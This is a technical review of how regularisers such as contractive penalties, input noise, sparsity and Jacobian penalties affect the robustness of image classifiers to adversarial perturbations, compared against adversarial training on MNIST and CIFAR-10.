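# Which regularisers make deep neural networks robust to adversarial perturbations

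## Adversarial perturbations, regularisers and how robustness is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker chooses to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The usual target is a deep neural network that classifies photographs. The change is often too small for a person to see, but the network misclassifies the picture, for example labelling a truck as a frog. A regulariser is anything added to training to favour simpler or smoother solutions. Researchers have long hoped that some regulariser would make networks robust, meaning that small changes to the input no longer change the predicted class. They have tried contractive penalties, which discourage a network from responding strongly to small input changes; training on noisy inputs; and sparsity, which leaves few of the network's weights or activations (its internal signals) non-zero.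 The standard comparison for all of them is adversarial training, in which the designer repeatedly attacks the network during training and trains it on the perturbed images.

In *Adversarial Examples*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) trace the study of adversarial examples to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got spam past linear filters by editing the body of the e-mail. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a deep network choose a given wrong class, and they found a barely visible one for every sample on every network they studied. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, an average change of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) was enough to bring small networks to 0% accuracy. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable, but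 the classifier still got half of them right.

The same experiments gave an early hint that regularisers can affect robustness. Szegedy and colleagues trained a linear classifier with several strengths of weight decay, a penalty on squared weights. Going from the weakest penalty to the strongest raised the average change an attacker needed from 0.062 to 0.14, but it also raised the error rate on ordinary test digits from 7.4% to 20%.

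### The size of a change

A network takes an image as a list of numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. A perturbation d is a list of the same length giving the change to each number, and a norm measures its size. The l2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number, regardless of how many others change.

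The attacker's budget, epsilon (ε), is the largest perturbation norm allowed. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An l-infinity budget of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the public leaderboard for this field, set the l-infinity budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet, and the l2 budget at 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

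These budgets are not interchangeable. An l2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each number by only a little over 2/255, though the attacker may instead concentrate the change on a few pixels. Changing every number by the full 8/255 covers an l2 distance of about 1.74. A robustness figure can therefore only be interpreted with its threat model: the norm, the epsilon, and what the attacker knows. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad, 2020) distinguishes white-box attackers, who have the model's weights and gradients, from black-box attackers, who have little or no such information and may only be able to query the model. RobustBench assumes a white-box attacker. Croce and colleagues call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient, since a real attacker could rotate or recolour the picture instead.

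### Why tiny changes add up

Training works by lowering a loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Let g be the input gradient, the list of derivatives of L with respect to each number in the image. For a small perturbation d,

L(x + d) ≈ L(x) + g·d

where g·d multiplies each entry of g by the matching entry of d and adds up the products. The attacker wants g·d to be as large as the budget permits.

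Under an l-infinity budget, the attacker can change each number separately, and does best by adding ε wherever g is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. Every product in the sum is then positive, and the loss rises by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ (the l1 norm) is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Under an l2 budget, the best direction is along g, with d = εg/‖g‖₂, and the loss rises by ε‖g‖₂. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that an attacker with an lp budget can raise the loss by ε times the lq norm of g, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The lq norm is known as the dual of the lp norm.

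For a three-pixel image with g = (2, −1, 2) and ε = 0.1, the l-infinity attacker chooses d = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and gains 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5, which is 0.1 times the l1 norm of 5. The l2 attacker chooses roughly (0.067, −0.033, 0.067) and gains 0.3, which is 0.1 times the l2 norm of 3. If a coin flip instead determines whether each pixel changes by +0.1 or −0.1, only one of the eight possible outcomes gains 0.5, and the average gain is zero.

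Random signs do tolerably well against three pixels, but they fall far behind the l-infinity attacker when there are thousands. If the n entries of the loss gradient g each have size m, the attacker gains εmn, while random signs mostly cancel and typically gain about εm√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is a factor of 55. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this argument against the then-common view that adversarial examples came from some extreme non-linearity in deep networks. They argued that even a linear model is vulnerable if it has enough inputs. They also turned the derivation into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes g once and takes one step of ε times its sign.

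A first-order approximation of the loss is a good guide to where a network's vulnerability comes from, but a poor substitute for an attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, one-step attacks and multi-step attacks. Vulnerability tracked the average gradient norm almost perfectly, whichever training method was used. But their attacker could change each pixel value by only 0.5% of the range, about a sixth of the 8/255 that later became standard. The approximation is less accurate at the larger budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) measured 56.1% accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network under FGSM at ε = 8/255, and 45.8% under an attack of twenty small steps. If the loss were linear within the budget, the single step would already be optimal, and the extra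 steps would not have lowered accuracy further.

### Jacobians, Lipschitz constants and the margin bound

The gradient g combines how the loss depends on the network's outputs with how the outputs depend on the image. The Jacobian J captures only the second. It is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, with 10 rows and 3,072 columns for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Two common measures of its size are the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For the 2 × 2 matrix with 3 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the Frobenius norm is 5 and the spectral norm is 4. The Frobenius norm is always at least as large as the spectral norm, so a penalty that keeps it small also limits the worst-case stretch.

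J describes the network at one point. A Lipschitz constant covers a whole region: it is an upper limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. It leads to a guarantee. Suppose the network's score for its chosen class exceeds the score for some other class by a margin m, and let K be a Lipschitz constant for that difference in scores. A perturbation of size ‖d‖ can shrink the margin by at most K‖d‖, and the answer cannot flip while the margin stays positive. So

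smallest perturbation that can change the answer ≥ m / K

with the smallest such ratio over all the wrong classes. With a margin of 2 and a constant of 4, nothing shorter than 0.5 can succeed. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proved the bound in this form. They also gave the version with a local constant, valid within a radius R of the image, where the guarantee cannot extend past R. If the constant describes the whole output vector rather than one difference of scores, the safe l2 distance is m/(√2·K), the form in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024).

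The distinction between local and global Lipschitz constants matters a great deal in practice. Szegedy and colleagues bounded the global constant of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, by multiplying the spectral norms of its layers. The eight norms range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is nearly 800,000. Dividing any realistic margin by that number gives a robustness guarantee too small to be useful. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that a network's slopes near a particular image can be far smaller than its global constant.

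Multiplying all of a network's outputs by ten also multiplies both K and the margin m by ten, leaving their ratio and every decision unchanged. Shrinking the outputs likewise lowers K without making the network more robust. A regulariser that lowers K therefore helps only if the margin does not fall with it. One response is to train on the ratio directly. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes an example, the Lipschitz-margin training of Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018), in which the loss requires a margin large enough to cover a chosen perturbation size.

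### What each family of regulariser tries to shrink

Contractive penalties add a term to the loss that grows with ‖g‖, with the Frobenius norm of J, or with the derivatives of each layer separately. The idea is older than research on adversarial examples. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cite the "double backpropagation" of Drucker and LeCun from 1991, which penalised the input gradient to improve accuracy on new data. Contractive penalties apply only at the training images, so they do not force the derivatives to stay small elsewhere. As training progressed in the same CIFAR-10 experiments, the average gradient norm fell on the training images but rose on the test images.

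Input-noise training adds random noise, usually Gaussian, to each training image and keeps the label. Because the noise has no preferred direction, g·d averages to zero, and the first-order term that the attacker exploits drops out of the training signal, leaving the second-order term. For small noise and a squared-error loss, this term is roughly a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm of J. Bishop described this link to classical regularisation in 1995. Noise training therefore penalises much the same quantity as a contractive penalty, but by sampling, and it treats all directions alike although the attacker needs only one. Goodfellow and colleagues compared noise with adversarial training on MNIST with a budget of 0.25. Their undefended network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. The error rate was 86.2% after training with random steps of ±0.25 on each pixel and 90.4% after training with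 uniform noise of the same maximum size. Training on FGSM images reduced it to 17.9%, although the test used the same weak attack as the training.

Sparsity reduces the number of terms in the sum. With weight sparsity, most connections are zero, so fewer paths carry a pixel's change through to the output. With activation sparsity, most internal signals are zero or held at a fixed value, and a unit whose output stays constant contributes nothing to J. *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (2022) connects this family to the margin bound. The benefit can disappear if the remaining entries of the gradient grow. In the three-pixel example, cutting the middle connection turns g = (2, −1, 2) into (2, 0, 2), and the l1 norm falls from 5 to 4. If further training then raises the surviving entries to 2.5, the norm returns to 5 and an l-infinity attack is as effective as before.

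### Adversarial training as the yardstick

Regularisers approach robustness through some proxy, such as a norm or a count of zeros. Adversarial training puts the attack itself into the objective. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the network's designer solves the outer minimisation. The inner problem cannot be solved exactly for a large network, so they approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack starts from a random point within the budget, takes a small step along the sign of the gradient, moves the result back inside the budget if it falls outside, and repeats. For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of 2/255 within a total of 8/255, then updated the weights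 on the perturbed images. Seven attack steps for each weight update mean that training takes roughly eight times as much computation, which is one reason a regulariser that needs little computation would be useful.

Robustness to PGD depended on training with the multi-step attack. A network trained at the same budget on FGSM images instead overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and showed no robustness to PGD. Network size also mattered, as small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image. The wide network correctly classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images (its clean accuracy) and, as already mentioned, 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

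Adversarial training overlaps with the regularisers it is used to judge. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that training on an even mix of clean images and their one-step attacked copies is equivalent, to first order, to adding a penalty of ε/2 times the dual norm of g. A gradient penalty is therefore adversarial training against an attack that treats the loss as linear. PGD also accounts for the loss's nonlinearity.

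Robust accuracy has risen since 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench at ε = 8/255, with a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. The most robust, MeanSparse, combines adversarial training with sparse activations and reaches 75.28%. Even these models have somewhat lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones.

### From minimal distortion to AutoAttack

Early work mostly reported minimal distortion, the size of the smallest perturbation found that changes the model's prediction, averaged over test images. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly when attacked with perturbations up to a fixed size ε. The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose one model needs an l-infinity change of 0.04 on each of ten images, while another needs 0.01 on nine of them and 0.40 on the tenth. The second has the higher average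 distortion, 0.049 against 0.04, but at ε = 8/255, about 0.031, its robust accuracy is 10% and the first model's is 100%.

Both measures rely on attacks, which can prove that a model is fragile but not that it is robust. An attack may miss a perturbation that exists within the budget, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and the distortion an attack finds is an upper bound on the true minimum. The margin bound is a lower bound on that minimum. Weng and colleagues based a score called CLEVER on it, but they estimate the local Lipschitz constant from gradients sampled around the image, so the score is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

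A weak attack therefore flatters the defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed two habits in particular, running PGD with a fixed step size and running it on the usual cross-entropy loss. Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as lost if any one of them succeeds:

- a version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes, on the cross-entropy loss
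- the same attack on a loss built from ratios of score differences, which does not change when the scores are rescaled
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses into another class
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients

They ran it on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues dropped only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, which is a large part of the reason adversarial training became the standard for comparison.

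Many of the larger drops came from gradient masking, in which a defence seems robust because gradient-based attacks fail to find perturbations that exist. Cross-entropy can easily cause this by accident. When a network is almost certain of its answer, g becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, even if J has not shrunk. PGD then has no direction to follow, but dividing the scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any decision.

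Regularisers are especially prone to this problem because many of them aim to shrink the gradient that the attacker follows. A smaller g after training, or a better score under PGD, could mean that the function is flatter or only that its slope is hidden from the attack. Researchers can distinguish the two with an attack that does not depend on that gradient, such as Square Attack, or with an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence.

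## The first direct comparison: contractive penalty against Gaussian noise on MNIST, 2014

Contractive penalties and input noise both push a network towards small derivatives. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) compared how robust they make a network. They trained the same small network with a contractive penalty, with Gaussian noise and with both, and measured how much an attacker had to change a digit to fool it. They called a network trained with the penalty a Deep Contractive Network, which the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes as perhaps one of the earliest defences.

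### The contractive autoencoder

The penalty came from research on autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an input x into an internal representation h, and a decoder, which rebuilds x from h. Researchers used the trained encoder as a starting point for a classifier. Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, added the squared Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian to the usual objective:

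minimise the sum over training images of [ reconstruction error + λ‖∂h/∂x‖² ]

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. On its own, the penalty would make h the same for every image. The reconstruction error prevents that, because the decoder can't reconstruct two different training images from the same h. Rifai and colleagues also made the decoder reuse the encoder's weights. Otherwise the encoder could shrink h and the decoder could enlarge it again, which would lower the penalty but achieve nothing else.

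For sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, the penalty has a simple form:

‖∂h/∂x‖² = Σᵢ [hᵢ(1 − hᵢ)]² · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ²

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight from pixel j to unit i. Computing the penalty takes about as much computation as the reconstruction error. Training can lower the penalty by shrinking the weights, or by pushing hᵢ close to 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is almost flat. It often did the second. On MNIST, 86% of the units in the contractive autoencoder had outputs below 0.05 or above 0.95, against 50% in an ordinary autoencoder.

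Rifai and colleagues designed the contractive penalty to learn better features and did not test it against attacks. A classifier built on their contractive autoencoder misclassified 1.14% of MNIST test digits, compared with 1.18% using an autoencoder trained to remove Gaussian noise and 1.78% using an ordinary one, so the penalty and noise already performed about equally well. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, noted that the penalty only encourages robustness to infinitesimal changes, a possible weakness that matters more for security than for feature learning.

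### From one Jacobian to a sum over layers

For a classifier with outputs y, the direct equivalent is to penalise the Jacobian J of the whole network:

loss + λ‖∂y/∂x‖

Gu and Rigazio considered this too expensive to compute during training, an obstacle that later work on whole-network penalties got around. They replaced it with one term per layer:

loss + Σⱼ λⱼ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖

where h₀ is the image, hⱼ is the output of layer j, and the last h is y. All the norms are Frobenius norms.

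The chain rule connects the two versions. In a network of three layers, J = J₃J₂J₁, and the norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms:

‖J‖ ≤ ‖J₃‖ · ‖J₂‖ · ‖J₁‖

The product of three positive numbers is at most the cube of their average. If the three layer norms add up to 1.5, their average is 0.5, so their product, and therefore ‖J‖, is at most 0.125. If the layer-by-layer penalty is small at an image, the overall Jacobian must therefore be small there too.

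The reverse does not hold, because one layer can undo what another does. For example, two layers could have diagonal 2 × 2 Jacobians, the first with 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and the second with 0.1 and 10. Each has a norm of about 10, so the bound on the overall norm is about 100, but their product is the identity matrix, whose norm is 1.41. The layer-by-layer penalty would heavily penalise both layers even though the network as a whole amplifies nothing. Gu and Rigazio acknowledged that their simplification limits the network's capacity. Szegedy and colleagues had noted the same asymmetry in their layer-by-layer Lipschitz bounds, where small values rule out adversarial examples but large ones do not prove that any exist. They had also suggested penalising those bounds but had not tried it.

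The fully connected networks that Gu and Rigazio tested used rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is either 1 or 0. The Jacobian norm of a ReLU layer is therefore the square root of the sum of the squared weights into the active units. Penalising this norm is close to weight decay, except that it skips the weights into inactive units. The networks already had ordinary weight decay, but Gu and Rigazio did not report a control run with more of it, so some of the benefit credited to contraction could have come from smaller weights alone.

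### Four networks under attack

Gu and Rigazio used four small MNIST classifiers. N100-100-10 has two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each and ten outputs, and N200-200-10 is the same but with 200 ReLUs per hidden layer. AE400-10 is a classifier built on an autoencoder, and ConvNet has two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers.

The attack was a cheaper version of the one from Szegedy and colleagues. For a wrong class l, it looks for the perturbation r that minimises

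c‖r‖₂ + L(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. If c is too large, r stays small and the attack fails. If c is too small, the attack succeeds with a larger change than it needed. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the right c for every image. Gu and Rigazio picked a single c per network, the one that gave the smallest total perturbation while still fooling the network on more than 99% of images.

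The size of the perturbation r was not capped, so every network misclassified essentially all of its adversarial examples. The networks can instead be compared by average distortion, the root-mean-square change per pixel. The printed formula omits the square root, but the reported values probably include it, because they are on the same scale as those of Szegedy and colleagues, who did take it. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so multiplying a distortion by √784 = 28 gives the l2 norm.

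| Network | Test error, plain | Test error, penalty | Distortion, plain | Distortion, penalty | Gain in distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N100-100-10 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.107 | 27% |
| N200-200-10 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.087 | 0.102 | 17% |
| AE400-10 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.098 | 0.106 | 8% |
| ConvNet | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.095 | 0.106 | 12% |

Distortion rose for all four networks, most for those that had been easiest to attack, and ended between 0.102 and 0.107. Three of the networks also made more mistakes on ordinary digits.

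Adversarial training does far better by this measure. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, trained a convolutional MNIST network on perturbed images from their own attack. This raised the mean l2 distortion by 78%, from 1.38 to 2.45, and lowered clean accuracy from 99.44% to 99.01%. The contractive penalty raised ConvNet's distortion by 12% and lowered its accuracy by 0.3 points. The networks and attacks differ, but hardly by enough to explain a gap this large.

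### Penalty and noise as a two-by-two experiment

For N200-200-10, Gu and Rigazio also trained with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1 on the input pixels, both with and without the penalty. They printed the results as a list. Together with the plain network, these conditions make a small factorial experiment, in which each ingredient is either present or absent:

| | No input noise | Input noise, σ = 0.1 |
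|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.6% error, distortion 0.087 | 1.8% error, distortion 0.095 |
| Contractive penalty | 2.0% error, distortion 0.102 | 2.2% error, distortion 0.108 |

The penalty alone adds 0.015 to the distortion and noise alone adds 0.008. If the two worked independently, using both would add 0.023 and bring the distortion to 0.110. The actual distortion with both was 0.108, so the penalty adds 0.013 when the network is trained with noise, compared with 0.015 without it.

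Some overlap is expected, since weak input noise acts much like a Jacobian penalty. Gu and Rigazio made this point, and preferred the explicit penalty because noise needs many passes through the data to have its effect. But the measured shortfall is only 0.002, and rounding alone could account for it, because the calculation uses four distortions, each rounded to three decimals and so possibly off by 0.0005. It is safest to conclude that the two gains roughly add up, as do the increases in test error, which are 0.4 points for the penalty, 0.2 for noise and 0.6 for the combination.

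Gu and Rigazio concluded that the penalty makes a network more robust than input noise does. This was true in the two settings they compared, but the penalty also reduced accuracy by twice as much. For each point of added test error, the penalty raised the distortion needed to fool the network by 0.0375 and noise raised it by 0.040, which is no real difference.

A further run added noise of the same strength to the hidden layers as well as the input. Its test error was 2.0%, the same as with the penalty, which makes the comparison fairer. Its distortion was 0.099, so the penalty's lead shrinks from 0.007 to 0.003.

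### A denoiser in front of the classifier

Gu and Rigazio had first tried cleaning the classifier's inputs without changing the classifier. They trained an autoencoder to turn adversarial digits back into the originals and leave ordinary digits unchanged. This worked well against existing attacks, reducing error on adversarial digits from nearly 100% to between 2.2% and 9.2%, even when the digits were made by attacking a different network from the one used to generate the autoencoder's training data.

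They also trained a denoising autoencoder to remove Gaussian noise, using no adversarial images. With σ = 0.1, it reduced the error to between 4.9% and 11.5%.

An attacker who knows about the autoencoder can treat it and the classifier as one longer network and compute gradients through both. Gu and Rigazio ran this attack on the stacks whose autoencoder had trained on adversarial digits. The attack needed an average distortion of 0.038 to 0.051, roughly half what the bare classifiers required. For ConvNet, adding the autoencoder lowered the required distortion from 0.095 to 0.038. They reported the same weakness for the denoising autoencoder but gave no distortion figures.

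Gu and Rigazio's explanation was that the autoencoder is trained without reference to the classification task. Its training keeps the average pixel error low but does not discourage small errors in the directions to which the classifier is most sensitive. By the chain rule, the stack's Jacobian is the classifier's Jacobian multiplied by the autoencoder's, and no term in the training objective keeps that product small. Gu and Rigazio therefore sought to train the whole network at once to be less sensitive to small input changes, which led them to the contractive penalty.

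*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes two later defences, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, that again placed a purifying network before the classifier. Athalye and colleagues broke that kind of defence in 2018.

### How much the comparison can bear

The attack is the weakest part of the experiment. When Rony and colleagues ran a later attack that searches for the best constant for each image, the values on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of more than 65,000. A single constant that fools the network on 99% of images must work on the hardest ones, so it changes the easier ones more than necessary. The average distortion therefore depends partly on how much the images vary in difficulty. Rony and colleagues also found that adversarial training shifts the best constants. A regulariser could plausibly shift them too, which would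 change the measured average without changing the true minimum by the same amount.

Cross-entropy, the usual choice for the loss L in this attack, also weakens it. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner compared seven attack objectives and found that cross-entropy performed worst. Their l2 attack and their attack that minimises the number of changed pixels needed only a tenth to a half of the distortion that the best earlier attacks required.

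The 2014 distortions seem too high. The undefended ConvNet's 0.095 is an l2 distance of 2.66. On their own undefended network, Rony and colleagues needed an average of 1.95 across all wrong classes, and about 2.5 even when they targeted the hardest wrong class for each image. The networks differ, so this is only a rough check. Still, if the 2014 attack overshoots by that much, the difference of 0.003 between the penalty and noise in all layers means very little.

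Gu and Rigazio tried only one noise level and one setting of the penalty, so their results don't show how distortion varies with clean accuracy for either method, and a different σ could have reversed the ranking. Noise of σ = 0.1 is mild for these digits. Szegedy and colleagues found that it raised the test error of similar small networks, trained without noise, only from about 2% to between 2.6% and 2.8%. Gu and Rigazio also reported no repeat runs, and the 0.2-point loss of accuracy from noise amounts to 20 digits in a test set of 10,000.

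The comparison did not include sparsity, although Rifai and colleagues had already observed that sparse autoencoders are probably also contractive. Because only averages are available, the results cannot be converted into robust accuracy at a fixed ε. They show only that, on small MNIST networks, both methods made one particular attack somewhat harder, with a small loss of accuracy, and that neither stopped it.

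In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) found the layer-by-layer form of the contractive penalty hard to compute efficiently for wide layers and said that it tends to lower test accuracy. The 2014 results are consistent with this loss of accuracy.

Recent work has returned to the idea. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) applies it to neural ODEs, which replace a stack of layers with a differential equation. On MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, the penalties improved average accuracy under attack by up to 30% over the same kind of network without them. In *DREG*, Martnishn (2026) used almost the same formula as Rifai and colleagues, summed over the layers of a classifier, and tested it in 960 training runs on images, text, tables and heart signals. Average accuracy was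 76.70%, compared with 76.27% with no regulariser. The corruptions in those tests were random noise and wrong labels, and Martnishn warns against extending the findings to adversarial perturbations. Gu and Rigazio had asked for a different follow-up, which would measure how much accuracy the layer-by-layer shortcut loses compared with a penalty on the whole network.

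## Penalising the Jacobian of the whole network

Gu and Rigazio penalised each layer separately in 2014 because they thought calculating the Jacobian J of the whole network during training would take too much computation. Later researchers found practical ways to penalise either J or the input gradient g. In principle, these penalties constrain the network less than the layer-by-layer version.

### Double backpropagation

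The oldest method is the double backpropagation of Drucker and LeCun, which penalises g. Ordinary training runs an image forward through the network to get the loss L, then works backwards to find how L depends on each weight. Double backpropagation adds another backward pass:

1. Run the image forward and compute L.
2. Backpropagate from L to the pixels, which gives g.
3. Add up the squared entries of g, multiply by λ/2 and add the result to L.
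4. Backpropagate from this new total to the weights, going through the calculation in step 2 as well.

The last step needs mixed second derivatives, which describe how the slope of the loss at a pixel changes when a weight changes. Take a network with one weight w, one input x, a target t and the loss ½(wx − t)². Its input gradient is g = w(wx − t), and the mixed derivative is 2wx − t. With w = 2, x = 1 and t = 1, the loss is 0.5, g is 2 and the mixed derivative is 3. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is 1, and that of the penalty ½g² is 2 × 3 = 6. If the penalty is weighted by λ = 0.1, the total gradient is 1.6 instead of 1, so the training step lowers w by 60% more.

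This example also has a loophole. When wx = t, g is zero no matter how large w, the slope of the network's output, is. The same thing happens in a classifier trained with cross-entropy, where g is the transpose of J multiplied by (p − y). Here p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Once the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, p − y is close to zero, and so is g, even if J is large. This explains the vanishing gradients behind some gradient masking.

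Penalising J itself closes the loophole, but J has one row per class, and each row needs its own backward pass. Sokolić and colleagues computed J this way in 2017. For ImageNet's thousand classes, this would take a thousand backward passes per training step.

### Making the penalty cheap

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, replaced the separate rows with a random mixture of them:

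‖J‖²_F = C × average over v of ‖v·J‖²

C is the number of classes and v is a random direction of length 1 in the space of output scores. The squared entries of v add up to 1, so each averages 1/C, while products of different entries average to zero. The average of ‖v·J‖² is therefore the sum of all squared entries of J, divided by C. Since v·J is the derivative of a single number, the sum of the scores weighted by v, one backward pass computes it however many classes there are.

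For the matrix with 3 and 4 on its diagonal, the squared Frobenius norm is 25. The direction v = (1, 0) gives an estimate of 2 × 9 = 18, v = (0, 1) gives 2 × 16 = 32, and the average over all directions is exactly 25. With ten classes, the standard deviation of the estimate from a single random direction can be as high as about 1.2 times the true value for one image, according to a bound derived by Hoffman and colleagues. Averaging over a batch of 100 similar images reduces this to about 12% of the true value, and the remaining errors tend to cancel across batches.

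In their MNIST test, using one random direction per image gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation. The penalty made training take about 1.3 times as long, and about twice as long for a larger network on CIFAR-10. Varga and colleagues had used the same estimator in 2017 but had not analysed its error or tested it against attacks.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, found a shortcut for g instead. They compute g once, take its direction d and treat d as fixed. They then measure the slope directly by taking a small step h along it:

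‖g‖² ≈ [ (L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h ]²

This approximation needs two ordinary backward passes and no second derivatives, and on CIFAR-10 networks it ran about 50% faster than double backpropagation. Its error also makes the penalty discourage curvature, because the measured slope exceeds the gradient norm ‖g‖ when the loss curves upwards along d. This helps because a small gradient protects an image only if the loss stays close to its linear approximation for every perturbation within the attacker's budget.

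### Dropout and weight decay as controls

Hoffman and colleagues added the weight-decay control missing from Gu and Rigazio's experiments and a comparison with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The table gives clean accuracy and the Frobenius norm of J on test images, averaged over five runs.

| Regulariser | MNIST accuracy | MNIST norm of J | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 norm of J |
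|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

Weight decay alone shrank the Jacobian's norm sevenfold on MNIST and fourfold on CIFAR-10, so the missing control could have mattered a good deal in 2014. The Jacobian penalty shrank the norm about thirtyfold on both. Dropout gave the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 but raised the norm by 60%, so a regulariser that helps a network generalise to new photographs can still make it more sensitive to small changes. The Jacobian penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.4 points, but this loss may be avoidable, since Hoffman and colleagues reused the penalty strength they had chosen for MNIST.

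With Gaussian noise added to the test digits, the network with the Jacobian penalty kept the most accuracy. In the adversarial tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, every network already had weight decay, and all but one architecture also had dropout, so the results show what the Jacobian penalty adds but can't be used to rank the three regularisers. Hoffman and colleagues attacked with PGD, in steps of 1/255 up to 32/255 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and with Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack. They found that the penalty helped against both attacks and could typically double the distance needed to fool a network before clean accuracy suffered much.

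### Comparisons with weak adversarial training

Early papers on these penalties often reported that the penalties beat adversarial training, but the adversarial training was weak. Hoffman and colleagues found that their Jacobian penalty did better than a baseline trained on FGSM images with a budget drawn at random between 0 and 0.01. Their PGD attack on MNIST could change each pixel by up to twelve times the largest budget used in training.

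Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, also compared their penalty with training on added adversarial images. They trained a network normally, then continued with a Frobenius penalty on J, which gave slightly better accuracy and robustness than using the penalty from the start. Their main attack was DeepFool, which treats the boundaries between classes as flat, steps to the nearest one and repeats until the predicted class changes. The distances below are the average l2 norm of the perturbation as a percentage of the image's l2 norm.

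| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST distance | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.08% | 20.67% | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 99.03% | 22.38% | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 99.25% | 23.43% | 88.56% | 1.43% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64% | 29.03% | 88.91% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 34.24% | 89.16% | 3.42% |
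| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.00% | 36.29% | 88.49% | 6.03% |

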